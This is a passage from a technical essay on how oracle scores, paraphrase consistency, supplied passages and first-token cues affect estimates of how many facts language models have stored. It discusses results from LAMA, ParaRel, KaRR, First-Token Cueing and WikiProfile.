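The difference between an average prompt and the oracle comes from two kinds of choice. The tester can find one good template for a whole relation, which would also help a user, or choose a different template for each fact, which requires the answer. Zhao and colleagues reported scores that roughly separate the two, using the 100 templates per relation in MyriadLAMA. Their "maximum" takes the best template for each relation, and their oracle credits a fact if any prompt succeeds:

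| Model | Solved examples | Average | Best template | Oracle | Gain per relation | Gain per fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | None | 11.0% | 42.5% | 62.1% | 31.5 points (62%) | 19.6 points (38%) |
| Llama3-8B | None | 34.3% | 71.0% | 87.6% | 36.7 points (69%) | 16.6 points (31%) |
| Llama3-8B | Four | 72.7% | 77.3% | 86.3% | 4.6 points (34%) | 9.0 points (66%) |
| Phi3-small | None | 42.6% | 68.3% | 86.4% | 25.7 points (59%) | 18.1 points (41%) |
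| Phi3-small | Four | 66.1% | 71.8% | 83.5% | 5.7 points (33%) | 11.7 points (67%) |

Without examples in the prompt, choosing a template for each relation accounts for most of the difference. Adding four examples in the same template as the question removes nearly all of this gain, probably because the examples already show the model what kind of answer to give. The gain from choosing a template for each fact shrinks less. Zhao and colleagues concluded that different facts prefer different templates, and that the oracle reveals the upper limit of what the models have memorised.

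The split is not clean, because the best-template score also includes an oracle choice for each fact. MyriadLAMA gives each subject about 2.5 names on average, and Zhao and colleagues used the name that worked best for each fact. In a separate template comparison in their paper, BERT-base's best-template score is 35.3%, apparently without this choice. If so, choosing the best name adds about 7 points. Counting those points as per-fact choice raises its share to about 27 of the 51 points for BERT-base, or just over half.

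The best template probably also had an advantage because it was chosen on the test facts. Jiang and colleagues chose their prompts on separate facts, but Zhao and colleagues describe no separate set. With about 600 questions per relation in MyriadLAMA, a rough calculation suggests that the highest scorer among 100 equally good templates would beat the average by three or four points by chance alone. That would account for little of the 36.7 points that Llama3-8B gains without examples, but it could account for much of the 4.6-point gain that remains with four examples.

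The split also depends on which prompts serve as the baseline. LAMA's own templates score 24.0% with BERT-base on nearly the same facts, more than twice MyriadLAMA's average of 11.0%, so about a quarter of BERT-base's 51-point gain only makes up for weak templates. Jiang and colleagues started from the default prompts. Choosing one prompt per relation raised BERT-base's score by only half a point, so almost all of the rise to 52.6% came from combining prompts or choosing among them fact by fact.

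### How guesses add up

Suppose that a model hasn't stored a fact, but each prompt has a probability g of producing the right answer anyway. One prompt fails with probability 1 − g. If the guesses are independent, all T prompts fail with probability (1 − g)^T, so the oracle credits the fact with probability

1 − (1 − g)^T

This probability grows quickly with the number of prompts:

| Chance per prompt (g) | 1 prompt | 10 prompts | 40 prompts | 263 prompts |
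|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 5% | 18% | 73% |
| 2% | 2% | 18% | 55% | 99.5% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 98.5% | almost 100% |

With a 2% chance and 40 prompts, the result is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. A model that had stored no facts would then have an oracle score above BERT-base's 52.6%, although each prompt alone would score only 2%.

But BERT's guesses are not independent. All the prompts about a person contain the same name and go through the same network, so they tend to produce some of the same answers. If all 40 prompts gave the same guess, the chance of success would stay at 2%. If they behaved like eight independent prompts, it would be 15%.

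MyriadLAMA has about 263 prompts per question on average, counting the different names, and BERT-base still misses 38% of the questions with all of them. Independent guesses with a 2% chance of being right on each prompt would have missed only 0.5%. But even if BERT-base had stored none of these facts, independent guesses with a chance of about 0.4% per prompt would have given it the same oracle score of 62%.

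Near-copies of a prompt add fewer different guesses than new sentences do. Zhao and colleagues found that two templates from the same handwritten original made BERT-base give the same answer 29% of the time, compared with 11% for templates from different originals. Jiang and colleagues' prompt pools fit this pattern. For BERT-base, paraphrases of the default prompts contained a better single prompt than the mined pool did (34.1% against 31.4%), but the more varied mined pool had the higher oracle score (50.7% against 47.9%). Variety could have raised the oracle score by reaching more stored facts or by producing more different guesses, and these results don't distinguish between the two.

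The problem is worst in relations with few possible answers. If six continents were equally likely, a random guess would be right one time in six, and at least one of ten independent guesses would be right 84% of the time. Six prompts that each always produce a different continent, regardless of the subject, would have an oracle score of 100%.

Oracle scores can also be inflated for relations with many possible answers if a few of those answers are common, because each prompt can supply a different one. Cao and colleagues found that the five most common answers cover 48% of the facts in an average LAMA relation. Five prompts that each always gave a different one of these answers would therefore have an oracle score of 48%, although the best of them would score only about 22% alone.

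Real templates favour different words. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the subject with meaningless text, the probability of "science" for the relation "instance of" averaged 8.3% over all templates but reached 52.8% with one. Such fixed preferences are less likely to explain the macro-averaged scores, because a LAMA relation has about 150 distinct answers on average and a few favoured words would cover only a small share of them.

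### Controls for the number of attempts

A tester can plot the oracle score against the number of prompts, averaging over random selections from the set. If the score levels off after a few prompts, more prompts add little. If it keeps rising, the later prompts may be recovering facts that are hard to recall or adding lucky guesses, and the curve alone can't show which.

Some of Jiang and colleagues' comparisons show how the oracle score for BERT-base grew with more prompts, though they didn't publish a full curve. Prompts made from the words between subject and object had an oracle score of 45.1%. Adding the prompts found with a parser raised it to 50.7%, and adding the default prompt for each relation raised it to 52.6%. Over the same steps, the score of the best single prompt rose only from 30.7% to 31.6%. The oracle score was still rising noticeably at around 40 prompts.

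Another control repeats the procedure with the subject hidden. The tester collects the model's top answer to each prompt and credits every fact whose answer is in the collection. The result is the score the set of prompts could reach using only the answers the model favors regardless of subject. A more demanding version swaps the subjects. For instance, the tester can put John Donne's name into all the birthplace prompts and check whether any of them produces Dante's Florence. This also accounts for guesses that vary from person to person, but not for guesses based on hints in Dante's name. Testing those would require an invented person with a similar name.

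As with earlier baselines, subtracting the control score would remove some facts that the model has stored. The facts that the model answers with the real subject but not in the control are more informative. Neither Jiang and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues report a control run for their oracle scores, so we don't know how much of the 52.6% or 87.6% would remain after excluding facts the model also answers in the control.

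Dong, Xu and colleagues (2023) ran the closest published test in *Statistical Knowledge Assessment for Large Language Models*, measuring how often scoring methods accept false facts. For each of 14 relations, they identified the answers that GPT2-XL favours when the prompt has no subject, then attached these answers to 100 subjects for which they were wrong. When only the model's top output counted, 3.8% of the false facts passed as known. When any of the top ten outputs counted, 64.3% of the false facts passed, compared with 17.0% of the true facts.

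Dong and colleagues deliberately chose the wrong answers the model was most likely to give, so the 64.3% is close to a worst case. Taking ten outputs from one prompt also differs from taking one output from each of ten prompts. The result still shows that a rule can accept false facts more often than true ones if it credits a fact whenever any of several attempts produces it. A similar rule also raises BERT's score on LAMA, where a single default prompt puts the correct word in the top ten for about 60% of facts, more than the oracle credits with 40 prompts.

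A fairer comparison gives wrong answers as many chances as the right one. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* does this for multiple-choice tests with ParaEval, which scores every option by its best paraphrase instead of rewording only the correct option. The equivalent for cloze prompts is to rank each candidate by its highest probability across all the prompts.

In the DirectX example, Intel's highest log probability over the three published prompts is −1.06 and Microsoft's is −1.77, so taking the maximum selects Intel and the fact counts as wrong. Under the oracle, the fact counts as correct because "DirectX is created by ___" ranks Microsoft first. Averaging the log probabilities also favours Microsoft. Taking the maximum isn't clearly better than averaging, since one overconfident prompt can determine the result. But a user could apply either rule without knowing the correct answer,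 which the oracle requires.

The tester can also require more than one success. With 40 independent guesses and a 2% chance each, the probability of at least one success is 55%, of at least two 19%, and of at least three 5%. Requiring several successes works well against isolated lucky answers but does little against a bias that many prompts share, because those prompts will make the same guess.

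### Requiring the wordings to agree

The strictest form of this control credits a fact only if every wording succeeds. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) built ParaRel, a set of prompts for this purpose, in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*. It contains 328 templates for 38 relations, about nine per relation. Experts wrote or selected the templates and then corrected them. Other annotators judged samples, and 95.5% of their judgements confirmed that the templates were paraphrases.

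Elazar and colleagues measured consistency as the share of template pairs for which the model gives the same answer. Eight templates make 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs. If the model names "Showtime" as the network that first broadcast *Homeland* with seven templates and "NBC" with the eighth, 21 pairs agree and the consistency is 75%. The answers can agree without being correct, so they also counted the facts that a model answered correctly with every template. *UniArk* (2024) also adds a measure of consistency that counts only correct predictions.

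| Model | Original LAMA prompt | At least one template correct | All templates correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 45.8% | 63.0% | 27.0% |
| BERT-large | 48.1% | 65.7% | 29.5% |
| RoBERTa-base | 39.0% | 56.2% | 16.4% |
| RoBERTa-large | 43.2% | 60.1% | 22.5% |
| Always the most common answer | 23.1% | 23.2% | 23.1% |

These scores are higher than the usual LAMA scores because Elazar and colleagues ranked only the possible answers for each relation and left out relations with several correct answers. BERT-large gets about 36% of the facts right with some templates and wrong with others. It gets another 34% wrong with every template, which they took as evidence that the model hasn't stored a large part of the facts.

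The strict test can credit a model with facts it hasn't stored. In the last row, a rule that always gives the most common answer scores 23.1%, more than either RoBERTa model, because its answer is the same for every template. It uses no information about the subjects. The test can also reject a stored fact because of one awkward template. Adding templates can only lower the strict score and can only raise the oracle score. The two scores show how much a model's answers depend on wording, but the number of stored facts may lie outside the range between them.

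For questions with open answers, passing the strict test is better evidence of knowledge, because no single answer is correct for many of the questions. *Same Question, Different Answers* applied the test to SimpleQA, a collection of difficult factual questions with short answers. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and two automatic checks rejected any that changed the meaning. Human annotators agreed with the checks on about 97% of a sample. GPT-4.1 answered 38.3% of the original questions correctly, but only 25.0% correctly in every wording. GPT-4o answered 19.8% of the original questions correctly, and 7.6% correctly in every wording.

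### Comparing probabilities instead of counting successes

Dong and colleagues developed an alternative that doesn't depend on which answer comes first. Their score, KaRR (Knowledge Assessment Risk Ratio), measures how much more probable the correct answer becomes when the text names both the subject and the relation:

KaRR = √[ P(y | x, r) / P(y | x) × P(y | x, r) / P(y | r) ]

Here x is the subject, r is the relation, and y is the correct answer. For Shakespeare's occupation, P(y | x, r) is the probability of "playwright" after text such as "Shakespeare works as a". P(y | x) is the probability of "playwright" averaged over other relations, as in "Shakespeare married a", and P(y | r) is its probability averaged over other people, as in "Dante worked as a". All three probabilities are also averaged over different names for the subject and answer and wordings of the relation.

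Suppose "playwright" has a probability of 20% with both subject and relation, 0.5% with the subject alone and 2% with the relation alone. The two ratios are 40 and 10, and KaRR is √(40 × 10) = 20. Dong and colleagues counted a fact as known if it scored above 22, so this one would narrowly fail. They chose the threshold to match the share of facts, in a sample of 200, that people judged GPT2-XL to know.

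If a prompt makes an answer likely whatever the subject, P(y | r) is high and the answer's KaRR score is lower. KaRR averages over prompts, so adding more makes the estimate more stable without giving the model extra chances to get a fact right. Dong and colleagues found that results were unreliable with fewer than four sampled prompts. In the test with false facts, KaRR accepted 1.9% of those and 16.9% of the true facts. Across 10,691 facts from 600 relations, it counted 12.3% as known by GPT2-XL.

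They also compared KaRR with human judgement. Annotators wrote several prompts for each of 410 facts, and other annotators rated GPT2-XL's answers. KaRR's ranking of the facts correlated with the human ranking at 0.43 (Kendall's τ, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship). Crediting the model's top output gave 0.17, and crediting any of the top ten gave 0.08. This is good evidence that KaRR measures reliable knowledge better than the other two methods, though its agreement with human judgement is only moderate.

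It is weaker evidence about facts that the model has stored but rarely produces. The human score was also an average over prompts, so a fact that the model produces for only one prompt would score low with both methods. KaRR can also give credit for guesses based on names. If a person has an Italian-sounding name, the model gives "Florence" a higher probability than it does for most other people, which raises the second ratio even if the model has no information about that person. Averaging over a subject's alternative names reduces this effect, but only where those names give different hints.

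### Different prompts for different facts, or more guesses

Some of the oracle's extra facts must be real recall. Jang and colleagues' controlled training showed that a model can learn a fact and still fail to produce it in certain wordings, so trying more wordings will recover some stored facts. Elazar and colleagues' results also suggest that some of the extra facts are recalled. On facts that BERT-large answered correctly with at least one template, its answers agreed for 65.2% of template pairs, compared with 48.1% on the other facts. If most correct answers came from scattered guesses, they should have been more common where the answers varied most. However, the agreement could partly reflect a bias towards common answers that the templates share, which would also make the answers both consistent and often correct.

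Jiang and colleagues refined their mined and default prompts by hiding one word at a time and letting BERT replace it with the word that best fitted the known facts. On the test facts, the best single prompt fell from 31.9% to 30.2% and the weighted prompts from 38.1% to 37.5%, but the oracle score rose from 47.9% to 50.8%. Jiang and colleagues saw potential for discovering better prompts, with some overfitting to the known facts. The higher oracle score is weak evidence of better prompts, because three of the four methods that a user could apply did worse. The fourth, a simple average of the best five prompts, rose from 33.8% to 34.7%. The oracle score may have risen only because the refined prompts failed on different facts from one another.

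*Same Question, Different Answers* defends the oracle reading for open questions. It argues that a model asked for the capital of France has thousands of cities to choose from, so even one correct answer across several paraphrases is strong evidence of knowledge. This is convincing if the alternative is a random choice among all cities, but a model that doesn't know the answer can still narrow the options to plausible ones. For Conti's birthplace, for example, BERT's top five candidates were all Italian cities.

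The argument is stronger for SimpleQA than for LAMA, because SimpleQA's answers are more varied and there are few paraphrases. LAMA's relations have many repeated answers, and MyriadLAMA tries hundreds of prompts on each question. Llama3-8B's oracle score of 87.6% without examples is especially hard to interpret, because a long output could contain several candidate answers. The score is the highest accuracy a tester could reach by choosing among these prompts. Other prompts might recover more facts, so the score is not an upper limit on what the model has stored, as Zhao and colleagues suggest it is. It isn't a lower limit either, because some of the correct answers are probably guesses.

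A practical test checks whether a model can use the different wordings without being told which one works. *Same Question, Different Answers* had models write paraphrases of each SimpleQA question and then give a single answer. GPT-4.1's correct answers rose from 39.4% to 41.8%, while its wrong answers hardly changed (50.0% to 50.2%). GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2% because it attempted many questions it had left unanswered before. An oracle score would include the 3.1-point gain but not the 28.7-point rise in wrong answers.

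## Passages and cues that carry part of the answer

The prompts compared so far contain no information about the test fact beyond the subject's name. A tester can also raise the score by adding more, such as a passage about the subject or the first few letters of the answer. Some of the correct answers then come from the added text rather than the model's memory.

### Four kinds of passage

In *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions*, Petroni and colleagues gave BERT-large each LAMA prompt together with a passage. They compared four kinds of passage:

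| Passage | Source | P@1 on T-REx |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 32.3% |
| Adversarial | The oracle passage for another fact with the same relation but a different answer | 31.8% |
| Generated | Five sentences from a separate language model | 31.1% |
| Retrieved | The first paragraph that a search system finds in Wikipedia | 43.1% |
| Oracle | The Wikipedia snippet that LAMA pairs with the fact, cut to five sentences | 62.6% |

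An adversarial passage is about the wrong subject and contains a plausible wrong answer, yet it lowers BERT's score by only half a point. Petroni and colleagues got this result by marking the prompt and passage as separate pieces of text, the format used in BERT's second training task, which was to judge whether one piece of text follows another. When they joined the prompt and passage into one text, adversarial passages lowered the average score over all of LAMA by 12.4 points. They suggest that the second task taught BERT to ignore unrelated text.

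The generated passages come closest to a test of memory, because all their information comes from a language model's parameters. However, they came from a different model from BERT, a left-to-right model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on news, so even a large gain would not have shown that BERT had stored the facts. The passages corrected 7.0% of BERT's answers and spoiled 8.2%. For the Italian footballer Giacomo Tedesco, the generated text describes someone who plays "fullback, wing or centre", which are rugby positions, and BERT answered "fullback". With the oracle passage, which describes him as a midfielder, BERT answered "midfielder".

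### Reading an answer and recalling it

The Tedesco example shows why a correct answer with an oracle passage isn't evidence of recall. BERT only has to find a word in the text that fits the blank. With oracle passages, 34.0% of the answers on T-REx changed from wrong to right, including 32.6% where the passage contained the answer. The effect is largest for years of birth, in another part of LAMA, where BERT got 1.4% right without a passage and 98.1% with the oracle passage.

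Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, tested how well models answer questions from a passage when they have probably never seen the facts before. They used nanochat, a family of small models with public training data. They searched that data for the answers to questions from SQuAD, a reading test that supplies a Wikipedia passage with each question, and found no text that gave the answer for about 29% of them. A nanochat model with 1.9 billion parameters answered 1.5% of these questions correctly from memory and 55.4% with the passage.

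The same model got 67.2% right with the passage when its training data did contain the answer. Gu and colleagues take the difference as a sign that stored knowledge helps even when the answer is in the prompt. This is plausible, but questions about widely covered facts may also be easier to read. A model can also lack the ability to find the answer in the passage. The smallest nanochat models, with 561 million parameters, got less than 9% right even with the passage.

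Recent models gain even more from a passage than BERT did. In *ListQA*, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026) asked questions whose answers are lists of 3 to 10 items, such as the songs for which an artist received a certain nomination. Their score combines the share of listed items that are correct with the share of correct items that the model lists. Supplying the source Wikipedia page raised the scores of all nine models tested this way by 34 to 65 points. It also changed the ranking. GPT-5.4 mini scored higher than Gemma 4 31B from memory, 27.0 to 16.0, but lower with the page, 75.8 to 80.5. On questions that connect two documents, *CORTEX* (2026) reports 47.2% for GPT-5.4 from memory and 96.1% with both documents.

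Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran conclude that the models can organise facts but struggle to retrieve them from their parameters. Their results show that when the models fail from memory, it's usually not because they misunderstand the question or can't write a list. But a page that contains the answer helps a model that never stored the fact as much as one that stored it and couldn't recall it. The gain from supplying the page therefore can't show how many stored facts the ordinary questions failed to elicit.

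One way to separate copying from recall is to put a false answer in the passage. *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models* (2024) does this and measures

log [ P(false answer | passage) / P(true answer | passage) ]

If changing "midfielder" to "goalkeeper" in the passage greatly raises this value, the model was mostly copying. If the value hardly changes, the prediction came mainly from what the model has stored.

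### Hiding the answer in the passage

In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao and colleagues retrieved passages for BERT-large in the same way as Petroni and colleagues, and P@1 on LAMA rose from 30.36% to 41.44%. When they masked the correct answer wherever it appeared in a passage, P@1 was 35.66%, so about half of the gain remained even though BERT could no longer copy the answer.

They explained the remaining gain with another test. For each passage that had contained the answer, they checked whether BERT could fill in the masked word from the rest of the passage. If it could, they called the answer reconstructable.

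| Facts | Passage | P@1 without passage | P@1 with passage | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer not in the passage (54.7% of all facts) | Unchanged | 25.37% | 23.26% | −2.11 |
| Answer in the passage (45.3% of all facts) | Unchanged | 34.83% | 64.13% | +29.30 |
| Of these, reconstructable (60.2%) | Answer masked | 39.58% | 60.82% | +21.24 |
| Of these, not reconstructable (39.8%) | Answer masked | 28.84% | 35.83% | +6.99 |

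The gain from masked passages is three times as large for reconstructable answers as for other answers. Reconstructable answers are also more common, so they account for roughly four fifths of the gain from masked passages. Cao and colleagues conclude that these passages leak the answer implicitly, because the remaining text is enough to identify it.

BERT may fill in a masked answer because the passage gives it away, or because the passage works as a better prompt for a fact BERT has stored. In "The Florentine poet Dante was born in ___ around 1265", the word "Florentine" gives the answer away. Without that word, the sentence is just another cloze prompt, and BERT may fill the blank from memory. The test counts both answers as reconstructable. Even with no passage, BERT scored about 11 points higher on the reconstructable facts than on the others. This fits the idea that it had stored more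 of them, though they may also have been easier to guess.

A tester could separate the two explanations by giving the subject an invented name throughout the passage. If BERT still fills in "Florence", the passage has leaked the answer. Cao and colleagues found that masked passages help mainly when BERT can work out the missing word, but they don't report such a control, so their result doesn't show where BERT gets the information.

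The result also varies between models. For RoBERTa-large, passages raised the score from 23.65% to 31.44%, but masking the answers lowered it to 24.44%, leaving about a tenth of the gain. The change was +11.87 points for reconstructable answers and −0.04 for the others.

Passages that don't contain the answer sometimes help too. In Petroni and colleagues' experiment, retrieved passages without the answer corrected BERT on 3.2% of all T-REx facts and misled it on 3.9%. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, found that larger models such as Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o answer correctly in 35% to 62% of cases where the passage doesn't contain enough information. Some of these were questions that the model had got wrong without the passage. The passage may have prompted the model to recall the fact, supplied one step of the reasoning or narrowed down a guess. *Empty Shelves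 or Lost Keys?* (2026) uses source text with the answer left out to test for stored facts.

### Supplying the first token

The beginning of the answer is a much smaller hint than a passage. People can often recall a name on the tip of their tongue once they hear its first sound. By analogy, Sok, Yeom and colleagues introduced First-Token Cueing in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, which places the first token of the correct answer at the start of the model's reply and lets the model continue. For a question about the host city of the 1900 Olympics, the reply might begin with "P" or "Par", depending on how the model divides "Paris" into tokens.

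They tested 16 open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with between 270 million and 72 billion parameters, on three English question sets. Their main results leave out answers that consist of a single token, because the cue would then be the whole answer. Results for some of the models are:

| Model | Wrong without the cue | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
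| Gemma-3 270M | 10,875 of 11,593 | 21.6% | 37.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 4,829 of 11,593 | 43.3% | 6.4% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 5,936 of 12,253 | 48.6% | 8.1% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 4,628 of 12,253 | 46.3% | 5.5% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 3,058 of 12,253 | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 4,006 of 12,411 | 44.5% | 4.8% |

The cue corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors in every model, and between 40% and 50% in all but the three weakest. Larger models made fewer errors, but the cue corrected about the same share of them. It also helped in all seven languages of a multilingual test, but it helped less in Russian and Arabic, where the first token is often a single letter.

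To find out whether the models had considered the right start themselves, Sok and colleagues took the model's most probable first tokens, up to a combined probability of 95%, and had the model complete an answer from each. They counted the question as correct if any of these answers was right, which makes the result an oracle score. They then split the errors by whether one of the model's candidates could begin the correct answer:

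| Model | Correct start among the candidates? | Errors | Corrected by the cue | Corrected by the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | Yes | 2,004 | 54.0% | 63.0% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | No | 2,624 | 40.4% | 24.8% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | Yes | 1,265 | 49.6% | 57.9% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | No | 1,793 | 44.6% | 22.6% |

In about two fifths of the errors, the model gave the start of the correct answer a reasonable probability but began with something else. These are the more convincing cases of failed recall, although the correct start can also be among the likely ones by chance. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models trained to follow instructions. Many of their wrong answers occur even though the right one has a substantial probability when the model commits to an answer, and this becomes more common as models get larger.

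In the other three fifths of the errors, no candidate matched the start of the reference answer. The oracle still corrected about a quarter of these, presumably through other forms of the answer, such as a surname without the first name. The cue corrected over 40%, so it led to many answers that the model could not have reached from any of its own likely starts. In these cases, the cue is also most likely to have given the answer away.

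### The objection that "P" suggests Paris

Paris is the only city beginning with P that has hosted the Summer Olympics. Someone who knows the host cities but not their dates could answer the question about 1900 from the first letter alone. With the same knowledge, a model would go from a wrong answer to a right one when given the cue, without recalling any link between Paris and 1900.

Some of Sok and colleagues' checks show that the gain doesn't come from the format or from starting with just any plausible token. A random first token lowered accuracy by 22.7 points on average. For the two Llama-3.1 models, the most probable wrong token lowered it by 7 to 15 points. Beginning the Llama-3.1 8B replies with "Given the question, my answer is:" changed accuracy by less than one point. But these checks don't rule out guessing, because a model that is guessing also needs the right letter to guess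 correctly.

Sok and colleagues also tested whether the cue works only by giving the answer away. If so, it should help most when no other answer begins with the same token. They counted how many answers in each dataset shared each first token, then compared the cue with the oracle on questions where the correct first token was not among the candidates. For Llama-3.1 8B, the cue beat the oracle by 8.4 points when only one answer began with the token, by 15 to 16 points when 2 to 20 answers did, and by 0.6 points when more than 20 did.

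This is weak evidence against the objection, because the question rules out most of the answers that begin with the same token. For example, "Par" could begin Paris, Parker or Parliament, but only Paris is a city. Sok and colleagues acknowledge that their count is only a proxy for the number of plausible answers a cue leaves open.

### The crossed-cue control

A more demanding test gives the model a wrong first token that is as plausible as the right one. Sok and colleagues did this for questions where the correct first token was not among the model's likely candidates. They used another language model to sort the questions by type of answer, such as person, location or date. They then paired questions of the same type and tested each question with the first token of its own answer and with that of its partner's.

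For example, they could pair a question about the 1900 Olympics with one about the 1948 Olympics, which London hosted. The model would then answer four times:

| Question | Reply begins with "P" | Reply begins with "L" |
|---|---|---|
| Host city in 1900 | Correct start | Wrong start |
| Host city in 1948 | Wrong start | Correct start |

Each token is the right start for one question and the wrong start for the other. Some tokens, such as "Leon" in "Leonardo", have an obvious continuation whatever the question. They make the model confident in both rows, so their effect cancels out. Sok and colleagues also chose pairs whose two starts had similar probabilities before the model saw either cue. In the main results, these probabilities differ by a factor of at most 2.7.

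They measured the model's confidence by the entropy of its next-token probabilities, averaged over the continuation:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Here p₁, p₂, … are the probabilities of the possible next tokens. H is close to zero when one token has nearly all the probability and large when many tokens are about equally likely. If the cue only limits the choice to cities beginning with a certain letter, the model should, on average, be equally confident after "P" and "L". If the model has stored something about the 1900 Olympics and Paris, it should be more confident after "P".

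| Model | Questions | Answer changed by correct start | Answer changed by wrong start | More confident after correct start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 2,332 | 74% | 78% | 66.7% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 1,485 | 60% | 63% | 65.0% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 2,845 | 83% | 89% | 64.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 1,760 | 80% | 83% | 60.0% |

The models changed their original answers about as often after a wrong start as after a correct one, so a changed answer isn't a sign of recognition. But each of the four models was more confident after the correct start on 60% to 67% of the questions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. With thousands of questions, a difference this large is very unlikely to be accidental.

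Sok and colleagues also used confidence to choose between the two continuations. With this method, Llama-3.1 8B answered 25.3% of questions correctly, compared with 15.3% without a cue and 30.1% with the correct cue. Across the four models, choosing by confidence achieved about a third to two thirds of the gain from the correct cue.

This is good evidence that the models have some information connecting the question with the correct answer, beyond the answer's type and the initial probability of its first token. It answers the simplest form of the objection, but it doesn't show that most of the corrected errors are stored facts. If a model identified the correct start in some questions and chose at random in the rest, a preference of 60% to 67% would mean that it identified the correct start in only about 20% to 33% of the questions. The real preferences are probably less clear-cut.

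The connection may also be a general association, which is weaker than a stored fact. Two painters are the same type of answer, but if the question mentions Paris, a French name fits better than a Dutch one. The model could then continue the correct start more confidently without having stored the fact, much as BERT gave Italian cities for a person with an Italian name. Matching narrower types, such as cities with cities, reduced Llama-3.1 8B's preference only a little, from 72.2% to 68.8% on a measure that scores each pair as a whole, but answers of the same narrow type can still differ in nationality or period. Other evidence makes stored facts more likely for many of the errors. When the two Llama-3.1 models reason in writing and have 16 attempts, they also solve most of the errors that the cue corrects.

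### Recognising a start without finding it

Even when a model recognises the correct start to an answer, it usually can't find it without help. Sok and colleagues had Llama-3.1 8B begin its answer to each question with each of the 36 letters and digits in turn. At least one of the 36 answers was correct for 64.2% of the questions, nearly as many as when it was given the correct first token (64.9%). But when the model chose among the 36 answers by total probability, it got only 52.2% of the questions right, compared with 50.0% for its ordinary answers.

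The model's confidence tends to favor its own mistakes. When its ordinary answer began with the wrong character, the model was more confident after the correct character than after a typical alternative in 82.7% of the questions, but more confident after the correct character than after its own wrong one in only 39.9%. Sok and colleagues suggest that choosing the right first character will need outside evidence, such as a retrieved passage, but a correct answer would then again depend partly on reading that evidence.

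## Stored facts that plain questions miss

The methods described so far change the question but don't show how many of the extra correct answers come from memory. Another approach is to test separately whether a model has stored each fact, then count the stored facts that ordinary questions miss. That count is M in the earlier equation. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues took this approach in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. Empty shelves are facts that a model never stored, and lost keys are facts that it stored but can't retrieve. They concluded that most factual errors in leading models now come from lost keys.

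Calderon and colleagues' benchmark, WikiProfile, has ten questions about each of 2,150 facts. The facts come from the opening text of Wikipedia articles, which is very probably in language models' training data. They tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI, from Gemma 3 1B to Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. For each question, they sampled eight answers without thinking (written reasoning before the answer) and eight with it, for a total of about 4.5 million answers.

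### Ten questions about one band

The Wikipedia article on the Scottish band Love and Money says that three former members of another band, Friends Again, formed it with the bassist Bobby Paterson. WikiProfile treats Love and Money as the subject of this fact, because it comes first in the text, and Paterson as the object. The model meets the fact in several forms:

| Test | What the model receives | Correct answer |
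|---|---|---|
| Source-text completion | The article's text, cut off just before Paterson's name | Bobby Paterson |
| Contextual question | The same text, ending in a question about the bassist's name | Bobby Paterson |
| Direct question | Only a question: which bassist formed Love and Money with the three others? | Bobby Paterson |
| Reverse question | Only a question: which band did Paterson form with them? | Love and Money |
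| Multiple choice | A direct or reverse question with four possible answers | As above |

The direct and reverse questions each come in two phrasings, one close to the article's wording and one more conversational. Each of these four also has a multiple-choice version, which brings the total to ten. The contextual question is there because a model trained for chat may continue the article reasonably without mentioning Paterson.

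Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions in an automated process. It first picked out names, dates and other items that it judged hard to guess and that had only one correct answer given the preceding text. Of the 33,709 candidates, 36% passed three further checks. Calderon and colleagues took 5,000 of those that passed and dropped a fact if any of its questions was trivial or, according to a Google search, had several correct answers. They also inspected 237 facts for which four leading models had all failed the same question, and removed 43.

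These filters protect well against faulty questions but less well against good guesses, because a language model judged what was guessable and the filters don't include a control in which the model can't know the facts.

### Encoded facts and known facts

Each question receives a grade, which is the share of correct answers among those that are clearly right or wrong:

g = correct / (correct + incorrect)

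Refusals and answers at the wrong level of detail don't count, but they make up less than 5% of the total. A fact is encoded if g is above 0.5 for at least one of the two source-text prompts, with thinking switched off. It is known if g is above 0.5 for all four plain questions, two direct and two reverse.

Suppose a model completes the article with Paterson's name five times out of eight. It answers the two direct questions correctly eight and seven times out of eight, and the two reverse questions six and four times. The fact counts as encoded because 5/8 is above one half. Although the model gave 25 correct answers out of 32, the fact doesn't count as known, because the score on one reverse question, 4/8, is not above one half.

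Combining the two definitions, with and without thinking, gives five profiles:

| Profile | Encoded | Known | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking | 36.2% | 61.6% | 72.2% |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 8.6% | 21.5% | 14.9% |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 31.6% | 12.2% | 10.9% |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.5% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
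| Encoding failure | No | No | 23.1% | 4.0% | 1.6% |

GPT-5 encodes 95% of the facts and Gemini 3 Pro 98%. Without thinking, GPT-5 fails to recall 34% of all the facts even though it has encoded them, and Gemini 3 Pro 26%. (The paper's introduction gives this range as 25% to 33%.) With thinking, these figures fall to 12% and 11%. With thinking off, facts that a model knows but has not encoded make up less than 0.5% of the total for every model, so they have no separate profile.

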